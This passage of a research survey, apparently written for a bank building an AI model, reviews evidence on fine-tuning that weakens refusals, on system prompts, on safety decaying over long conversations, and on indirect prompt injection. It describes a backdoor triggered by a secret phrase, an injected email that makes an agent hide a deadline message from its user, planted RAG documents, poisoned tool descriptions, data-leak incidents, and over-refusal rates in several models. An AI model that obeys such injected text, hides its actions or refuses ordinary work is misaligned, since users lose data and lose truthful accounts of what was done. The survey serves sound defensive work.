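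Most of the training sets came at least partly from other models. In one experiment, training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but many of the trained model's answers were incoherent. The researchers acknowledge that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Remedies in training

The remedies below come from separate experiments with different models, requests and judges, so rates are comparable only within a row. All rates are for harmful requests made after training on harmless data.

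| Remedy | Before fine-tuning | After, no remedy | After, with remedy | Cost or weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the data | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% to 22.1% | Effect on usefulness not measured | Qi and colleagues |
| Restrict or correct the weight changes (three existing methods) | 35.4% | 47.5% | 36.8% to 40.6% | Needs the weights; accuracy within 0.2 points | Wang and colleagues |
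| Add a reusable safety component (SafeGene) | 35.4% | 47.5% | 33.8% | Needs the weights and 3,000 safety examples | Wang and colleagues |
| Build safety into the main training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 0.8% | Average ability score of 27% instead of 48% | Shang and colleagues |
| Train an ordinary model with a safety-pretrained one as its teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% | Extra training before fine-tuning; ability score of 48% | Shang and colleagues |

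The simplest method is to mix safety examples into the training data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. In the 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reversed between 37% and 46% of the damage, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250. The bank could do this even through a provider's service, but it should check that the model still answers ordinary questions about fraud.

Other methods limit which weight changes can take effect. Many developers already use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves each large grid of weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction $BA$, which is added to give $W + BA$. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, $B$ and $A$ might together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA does not protect safety by itself, since Fraser and colleagues used it in the runs that made their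 open models more harmful.

SafeLoRA, one of the three existing methods in the table, restricts the correction to certain directions. It helped on Qwen2.5-7B but hardly at all on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the rate fell only from 54.8% to 52.2%. SafeGene learns a separate safety correction once, then adds it to each fine-tuned model and adjusts its strength layer by layer. It scored best in the comparison, but its developers ran the test and left the competing methods at their default settings. On the larger model, it beat the runner-up by only three points.

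Chhabra and colleagues tried a repair that needs no further training. They took the refusal direction from the original Llama-2 and strengthened it in the weights of the medical version. The search program's success rate fell from 31% to 4%, but in another test the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The original direction still works in the medical version, which suggests that medical training left much of the refusal mechanism in place.

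Building safety into the main training gave the strongest protection. Shang and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had been trained on web pages rewritten to be safer. Both then received the same ordinary safety training and one round of fine-tuning on school mathematics. The safety of the model trained on rewritten pages barely changed, while the other model became far less safe.

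The safer model was also much less capable. It scored 27% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and 21% on one of common sense, roughly what guessing would achieve. A less capable model may be less able to give harmful help, which may explain some of its apparent safety.

To keep the protection without that drawback, the researchers used the safe model as a teacher. An ordinary model, the student, wrote replies, and the researchers used the teacher's predictions to correct them word by word. The student remained as capable as other ordinary models and kept much of the protection. Llama-3-8B benefited less, with a rate of 11.9% after fine-tuning instead of 16.7%. The experiment used only one teacher, and the student's advantage disappeared once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. A bank would need its provider to do this training.

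Screening uploaded data is a defence against people who deliberately train a model to be harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21% of the answers in an openly harmful training set, while GPT-4 flagged them all. Neither flagged a subtler set that also removed most refusals. Screening also can't catch ordinary data, such as a bank's chats, which contain nothing harmful but can still weaken refusals.

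Even careful filtering can miss a problem in data that another model wrote. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on lists of numbers from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A bank that generates practice chats with an AI model should therefore check that model's behaviour as well as the text of the chats.

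Testing the finished model catches accidental damage that screening cannot, but it is less reliable against sabotage. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase. A bank that downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model cannot rule out such sabotage with a standard test, though it has little reason to fear it when training on its own chats.

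## Experiments that change the instructions, the conversation or the users

A developer can change how a model behaves without adding documents, tools or training. For example, the bank writes a system prompt, some of its customers chat for an hour instead of asking one question, and those customers differ from the people who wrote the provider's tests.

Experiments that change the instructions, the conversation or the users measure three outcomes. Harmful compliance means the model helps with something it should refuse. Unfair treatment means people get worse or different answers because of who they are. Failure to help means someone with a legitimate need doesn't get a correct answer. A change that reduces one can make another worse.

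### Instructions about when to refuse

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) varied the system prompt while keeping users' requests the same. They wrote vague and more explicit versions of eight kinds of prompt, which prioritized actions such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. They tested 13 models, most of them on 850 requests, some harmful and others that only sound harmful.

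A prompt can raise the refusal rate because the model gets better at recognising harmful requests, or because it refuses more of everything. To tell these apart, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

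$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means the model is more likely to refuse either kind. The last two columns of the table give the refusal rates for a model whose $d'$ and $c$ exactly equal the averages.

| System prompt | $d'$ | $c$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
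|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit conditions and a default for unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

Models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, when the instructions were clearer, and the differences in $d'$ could be due to chance. The average $c$ was 0.30 for prompts that gave priority to refusing and 0.55 for prompts that gave priority to answering. At an average $d'$, a model would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with the first kind of prompt, and 74% and 4% with the second. All 13 models had a lower $c$ when the prompt gave priority to refusing.

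The choice of model affected $d'$ far more than the choice of prompt. If the bank wants an assistant that can tell fraud victims from fraudsters, it should look for a better model. The prompt mostly determines which mistake the assistant makes more often, which still matters if one mistake costs the bank much more than the other.

The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is some evidence that the shift occurs in current commercial models. That evidence is limited because each of the three received only 28 to 30 requests. The labelling is another weakness, because a small Llama model assigned the initial labels and a human rater agreed with the final ones on only 72 of 105 responses from the three commercial models.

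Prompts can change more than refusal. Those that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3% to 47.4%, the largest such increase in the experiment. When a model has tools, the system prompt can have a much larger effect, as Cartagena and Teixeira found with GPT-5.2.

Instructions can greatly affect how often models fail to help. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models 141 research questions about designing proteins, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% under one neutral system prompt. The researchers, who work for a company, then tried four alternative prompts on 36 of the questions with five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. Many of these questions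 are borderline, and a small shift in willingness to refuse matters most for requests that a model was already close to refusing. This may be why the effect was so much larger than in Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages.

Weidener and colleagues attribute the Claude models' refusals mainly to Anthropic's service rather than to the weights, because nearly all the refusals had the same reason code. If they are right, the bank could not remove these refusals by rewording its prompt. Refusals can be stable and still be poorly judged. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at separating ordinary questions from risky ones. Grok 4.20 was the best of all the models at this but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

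### Telling the model who the customer is

The bank might add a line to its system prompt saying that the customer is a student or has a disability, so that the answers suit them. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such information has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. The study tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 50 descriptions of people that covered race, religion, politics, health and other protected categories.

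In one experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user, and a classifier scored how negative the text was. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when a user from group $i$ asks about group $j$, the measure of bias for group $j$ is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij},$$

averaged over all the groups described. It is zero if the model is equally negative about a group whoever asks.

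The average was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and close to zero for GPT-4o-mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who keep economic inequality and worker exploitation going. When the same information was in the user's message, Claude described them neutrally as people who draw ideas from both sides.

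In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared each ranking with the one the model gave without information about the user, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Four cases form six pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one of them, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Gemini 1.5 Pro's two rankings of the transplant patients differed by one such swap. It ranked them A, B, C, D when the user's message said that the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. It explained the second ranking in slang.

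In five of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved rankings further from the original than stating it in the user's message. When the prompt only hinted at identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints were in the user's message.

The comparison is flawed because the two versions differed in more than position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Some of the effect may come from that instruction, and a bank that leaves it out might see less bias. The models are all from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

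Neumann and colleagues do not judge which of the differences are unfair. A student and a pensioner may well need different answers about overdrafts, but the order of patients on a transplant list should not depend on who asks. The bank can check its own assistant by sending the same question with different customer descriptions and comparing the answers, but it may not control every instruction. Neumann and Singh point out that a user's stored preferences and the platform's rules can also affect the input, so it is hard to trace a change in behaviour to one of them.

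### Longer conversations

Many safety tests score a model's reply to a single message. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models in conversations where the user kept pursuing a harmful request. One request was for specialised medical advice, such as doses, and the other was for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user. The table shows the share of replies that a separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, classified as safe.

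| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The exact rates depend on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording an automated judge's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses between 13.3% and 37.5%. The table's declines of 56 to 78 points are much larger than that difference. A more serious limit is that the experiment used only two requests and no leading commercial model.

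It also didn't separate the effect of length from that of persistence, because no model had a long harmless conversation before the harmful request. Length alone probably matters less than persistence, since long input by itself did little to weaken most models' refusals in the experiments with documents and browser agents. Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages became milder over time while the assistant's replies continued to get less safe. They suggest that a model's earlier concessions, which stay in its input, make further ones more likely. The milder messages are not firm evidence for this, because a mild follow-up question can still pursue the harmful goal.

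Long conversations are riskier even if the model never gets worse, because it has more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 51 would be

$$1 - 0.98^{51} \approx 64\%.$$

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened.

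A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations the company had selected as likely to go wrong.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported further gains in May. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 50% refers to the share of responses that were safe, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, since it can't exceed 100% afterwards. The May test was therefore probably much harder than the October one, and the two results do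 not form a trend. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

The May update also gave ChatGPT short notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations. A bank that builds on OpenAI's API should ask whether its assistant receives these notes. The bank could instead limit the length of each chat, which would remove earlier concessions from the input but also any earlier signs that the customer was in distress.

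A safety instruction may help with long inputs. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests whose harm is apparent only when a model combines several pieces of information. A system prompt with an instruction to consider that harm made three models safer, though its effect on refusals of harmless requests varied.

### Customers who differ from the test

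Some customers will write in languages that the provider's safety training barely covered. The model may refuse harmful requests less reliably in those languages because of mismatched generalisation: it can learn a language in its main training without seeing many refusals in it. The bank could test this by having people translate its harmful test requests and comparing the refusal rates with those in English. It should also translate ordinary questions about fees, since a model that understands a language poorly may look safe only because its answers are useless.

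A model that does well when tested alone may fail to help the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having it at home. They then named conditions that might explain it and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

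Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was most often a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

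| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of about 48% at most. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

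Information was lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. These omissions help explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, on average, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario.

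The second loss was larger because participants often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

The models made some of the mistakes themselves. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

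Standard tests did not predict these failures. On questions from medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how real people would do. Testing the bank's assistant only with simulated customers could therefore give misleading results. Results from the simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment may not apply to real people either, although that user was meant to be unusually persistent rather than typical.

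The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones would probably do better when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would help real users or just widen the gap. The participants were not ill, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions.

Unlike the models in the trial, the bank's assistant can look up a transaction instead of relying on the customer to mention that the payment went abroad. A tool can therefore make this kind of failure less likely, but the customer still has to understand the explanation and act on it. The bank can only find out whether customers do so by testing the assistant with real customers.

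## Attack tests through connected data

In most of the experiments so far, the harmful request came from the person using the model. Once a developer connects the model to emails, web pages or shared files, a stranger can also give it instructions by writing something it will read, without ever opening the application.

The model receives the stranger's text, the bank's rules and the customer's question as one sequence of tokens. A database can keep a customer's entry separate from its commands, so that it never executes the entry. Language models have no such separation, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can mark which text is only data, but in his view the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish data from instructions.

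Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They argued that attackers can reach users remotely through a model that reads retrieved text and can call other software. They classified the possible attacks and demonstrated some on their own test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### One email, step by step

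A scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an attack works on an email assistant:

1. An attacker sends an employee what looks like a marketing email. Part of its text is addressed to the assistant.
2. The employee asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls a tool that returns the inbox, including the attacker's text.
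3. That text tells the assistant to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary.
4. If the model complies, it makes the tool call and then writes a normal summary of the other emails.
5. The employee sees nothing odd and misses the deadline.

Nobody broke into the mail server, and every tool worked as designed. A filter on the user's request, which worked well in one of the retrieval experiments, would not help because the employee's request was harmless. Refusal training may not help much either, since people often ask an assistant to mark emails as read. The model would have to detect that this instruction came from someone other than the employee.

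### Planted documents and dishonest connectors

An attacker does not always need to give the model instructions. Someone who can add a page to the bank's document collection could write that customers should report fraud by calling a certain number, which is the attacker's own. The assistant would then repeat the number as if it were bank policy. *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out that such a document must pass two hurdles, so

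$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{model adopts the claim} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

It can be easy to get a planted text retrieved and to get the model to follow it. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% across about 2,000 questions after adding 100 texts to a collection of millions, an average of about 20 questions per planted text. Because the attack needs both steps to succeed, each step must also have succeeded more than 90% of the time.

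The attacker must be able to add text to the collection. That should be hard if the collection holds only the bank's own policies, but easy if it includes customer reviews or public web pages. Planted text can also keep working across many questions and sessions, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, whereas the marketing email affects only the person who received it.

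Many developers now add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors. Whoever runs a connector writes its tool descriptions, which also go into the model's input. A dishonest operator can hide instructions in these descriptions, so the attack can begin before the model calls any tool.

*MCPTox* (2025) tested this attack on real connectors. Attack texts written for emails and web pages succeeded far less often when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. But attackers can write texts specifically for tool descriptions, so a bank that has tested its assistant with malicious emails still knows little about its exposure to malicious connectors.

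Checking a connector before installing it is not enough. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes instructions written in characters that human reviewers cannot see, and connectors that their operators change after users trust them. MCP does not tie an approval to a fixed version of the connector's description. The bank could keep a copy of each description it approves and block the connector if the text changes.

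Developers can also limit what the tools accept. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) compares connectors that contain common mistakes with hardened versions. The hardened versions allow only listed values for sensitive inputs, and the connector's own server checks those values. An email tool that accepts only the customer's registered address would reject any other address, whatever instructions the model had read.

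### Two public competitions

The largest public test of 2025 was a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour the attackers tried to cause.

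Instructions hidden in outside data worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. Participants could choose where to spend their effort, so differences in effort may explain part of the gap.

These rates are per session, and a session could include many attempts. The overall rate was 12.7% per session but about 3.4% per attempt (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). A reader who compared one competition's rate per session with another's rate per attempt could see a large improvement where there was none.

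Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up on indirect attacks, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, so these rates understate how often agents took harmful actions. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate. In the email scenario, if an agent marked the message as read but mentioned this in its summary, the competition would have counted the attack as failed, although the employee might still have missed the deadline.

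Attacks that beat the strongest model also worked well on the others. The 44 attacks in the study's test set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks on Qwen, all chosen because they had failed against every closed model. A bank that uses these published attacks to test a closed model could therefore learn almost nothing from a pass.

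Newer models do better. Gray Swan later built a harder test from 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in how its models compare, though it tested them without their extra safeguards.

All these contests used simulated tools and scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer contest targeting the agent software that companies deploy, so its results should be more informative about finished applications.

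### The same model in different settings

A system card is a provider's report of a model's test results. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives attack success rates for the same models in three settings. In computer use, the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The rates below are shares of attempts, measured with the models' reasoning modes on. The first three columns show rates without additional safeguards.

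| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Browsing with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |

Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 66 times as often in browsing as in coding. One likely reason is that a browser agent can take many actions, including filling in forms and downloading files, as Anthropic notes in a post on its defences.

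The tests also used different attackers, and stronger ones may account for part of the 66-fold gap. In coding, a Gray Swan program called Shade, trained against earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In computer use, Shade trained directly on the 14 test scenarios. In browsing, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments.

Comparing models avoids most of this problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally hard to attack in coding, but in browsing, attacks succeeded eight times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 5. A bank that saw only the coding results would have missed this difference. Sonnet 5 was the safest of the four in browsing but only the third safest in computer use.

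An attack success rate of zero can also become outdated quickly as attacks improve. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version. The new version succeeded against Opus 4.7, a newer model than 4.6, in 60% of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts. In browsing, the success rate against Opus 4.8 also rose, from close to zero on Anthropic's earlier automated test to 31.5% when human experts wrote the attacks.

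This is a reason to be cautious about the zeros in the last column, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats as a sign that the problem may be solved. If 2.3% of similar environments were vulnerable, a test of 129 environments would still find no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time ($0.977^{129} \approx 0.05$). The red-teamers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. The safeguards in that column, called auto mode, are part of Anthropic's own products, so a bank that builds a browsing agent on the API may not have them.

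Few other providers published enough results for the same comparison. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one prompt injection score, for connectors, and that Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

### From success rates to real attacks

Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

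Real attempts are not independent, and the computer-use results show how far off the formula can be. Opus 5's rate of 0.54% came from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios (66%) would have had at least one success. Instead, all the successes were in one scenario, where about 7% of attempts succeeded. The bank therefore can't learn much about its own application from an average rate, because the application could resemble that scenario or the other 13.

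Attack attempts also depend on each other for other reasons. Attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works, which raises their success rate over time. But a burst of failed tool calls can alert the developer, who can then block the attacker. Attack text that works can also affect every agent that reads it on a public web page, so many applications built on the same model could fail together.

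Attackers in the tests had advantages they would rarely have in practice. In the follow-up competition, they could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, and warn that the rates do not measure how often real attacks happen. The competition left out attacks that unfold over several turns, which might work better.

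To estimate how often its assistant will fail, the bank needs to know how many malicious texts it receives:

$$\text{successes per day} = \text{texts read per day} \times \text{share that are malicious} \times \text{success rate}.$$

Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and 1% of malicious ones succeed. If one email in a thousand is malicious, the bank can expect a successful attack every ten days. If one in a million is malicious, it can expect one about every 27 years. Attack tests can prove that an attack is possible and measure how often it succeeds, but they don't measure how common attacks are. Developers have to get that from records of applications in use.

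### Limiting what an attack can do

Even if some attacks will always get through, the bank can limit the damage. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks that theft, but developers can easily overlook a way for the agent to send data out. Even loading an image can leak data, because the requested web address can contain the stolen text.

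The bank's assistant has all three, since it reads customer records, sees payment references written by strangers and sends emails. Restricting the email tool to the customer's registered address would block the obvious way to send data to outsiders, with little downside. But a malicious payment reference could still cause the assistant to send that customer a misleading message from the bank itself.

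Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes. Meta's rule therefore covers the attack on the deadline email, which marks an email as read. Willison's rule would not stop that attack, because no data leaves the inbox.

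Another approach separates commands from data in the application's design. Software fixes the list of permitted actions from the user's request alone, before the model reads anything untrusted. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH with one of the first major publications on such designs, in 2025. For a request to summarise the inbox, the list would contain "fetch emails" and "write summary". The attacker's text could not add "mark as read", but it could still make the model leave the deadline out of the summary.

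The table applies these designs to the email assistant. The first three rows are Meta's options.

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only emails from trusted senders | The attacker's text never reaches the model | The assistant ignores new customers and other strangers | An attacker takes over a trusted account |
| Remove access to private data | There is nothing sensitive to steal | The assistant cannot work with the user's real inbox | It sends spam or false information |
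| Require a person to approve emails and changes | The agent cannot act alone | Approvals take time | People approve without reading |
| Fix the actions before reading the emails | Hidden text cannot add a new action | The assistant cannot decide its next step from what an email says | The summary is false or incomplete |

Meta accepts that some useful agents will not fit its rule, such as those that run in the background, where stopping for approval would be disruptive. Meta also lets an agent switch between pairs during a session. For example, an agent could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any private files.

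Filters add another layer of protection, though Willison distrusts them because a product that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. In browsing, Anthropic's auto mode stopped more than 99% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8. In computer use, a simpler filter cut the attack success rate against the same model only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and attackers succeeded in eight scenarios instead of seven. So how well a filter protects a model also depends on the setting.

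None of these measures removes the underlying flaw, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will. Developers solved SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by using queries that separate data from commands, but he knows of no equivalent for language models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in general but sees rapid progress in blocking specific cases.

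David C recommends that developers assume an attacker can use any tool the model can, and use ordinary software to enforce the limits. He also passes on a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's email could not look up account records until it started afresh. He suggests that if a bank cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model. That might rule out letting the assistant make payments based on an email, but still allow it to summarise one.

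## Reported failures in deployed applications

Attack tests take place in simulations, while reports from real products cover failures in software that companies were already using and weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in that software. These reports are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody ran the same application without the faulty part, and the company explaining a failure often has a stake in the explanation. But they include mistakes that the experiments left out.

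### Data leaks through workplace assistants

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft had connected it to customers' emails and files through RAG. The security firm Aim Labs found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak any company data in its input. The victim did not have to click on anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

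Microsoft's defences against this kind of attack failed. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and then got around the software that removes links. Both defences are part of the application, not the supplied model. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May. Customers did not need to install anything.

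The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. The score measures how bad an attack could be, so a high score does not mean that anyone was harmed. Willison (2025) called the method a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

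ServiceNow's Now Assist platform lets companies run agents that handle internal requests. By default, it grouped agents into teams whose members could find one another and pass on work. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that planted instructions could reach an agent with few permissions, which would then pass the task to an agent with more. The second agent could copy data or change records.

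The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. However, AppOmni lists the customer's choice of language model among the weaknesses, so the supplied model mattered too. AppOmni's remedies are mostly settings that customers must change themselves to have a person supervise the agents, stop agents from overriding that supervision, and separate agents with different duties.

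AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, so it profits if customers take the risk seriously. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, labels the finding "risk research, not an incident report", which seems right. The finding still points to a gap in the experiments with tools, which tested one agent at a time. Each ServiceNow agent could have passed such a test, much as each capability in Spera's small example was harmless alone.

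The security firm Varonis found that a link could put an attacker's instructions into an employee's chat with Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. Rovo works across Atlassian's project and document software, and customers can connect it to Slack, Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and dozens of other services. One click on the link was usually enough to make Rovo retrieve sensitive material, which its web-browsing agent could then post outside the employee's company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* does not name the model Rovo uses or mention any victims.

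The attacker's text arrived by email in EchoLeak, but in Rovo it was in the place meant for the employee's request. A filter that checks only retrieved documents would have missed the Rovo text, and the audit trail looked like ordinary research.

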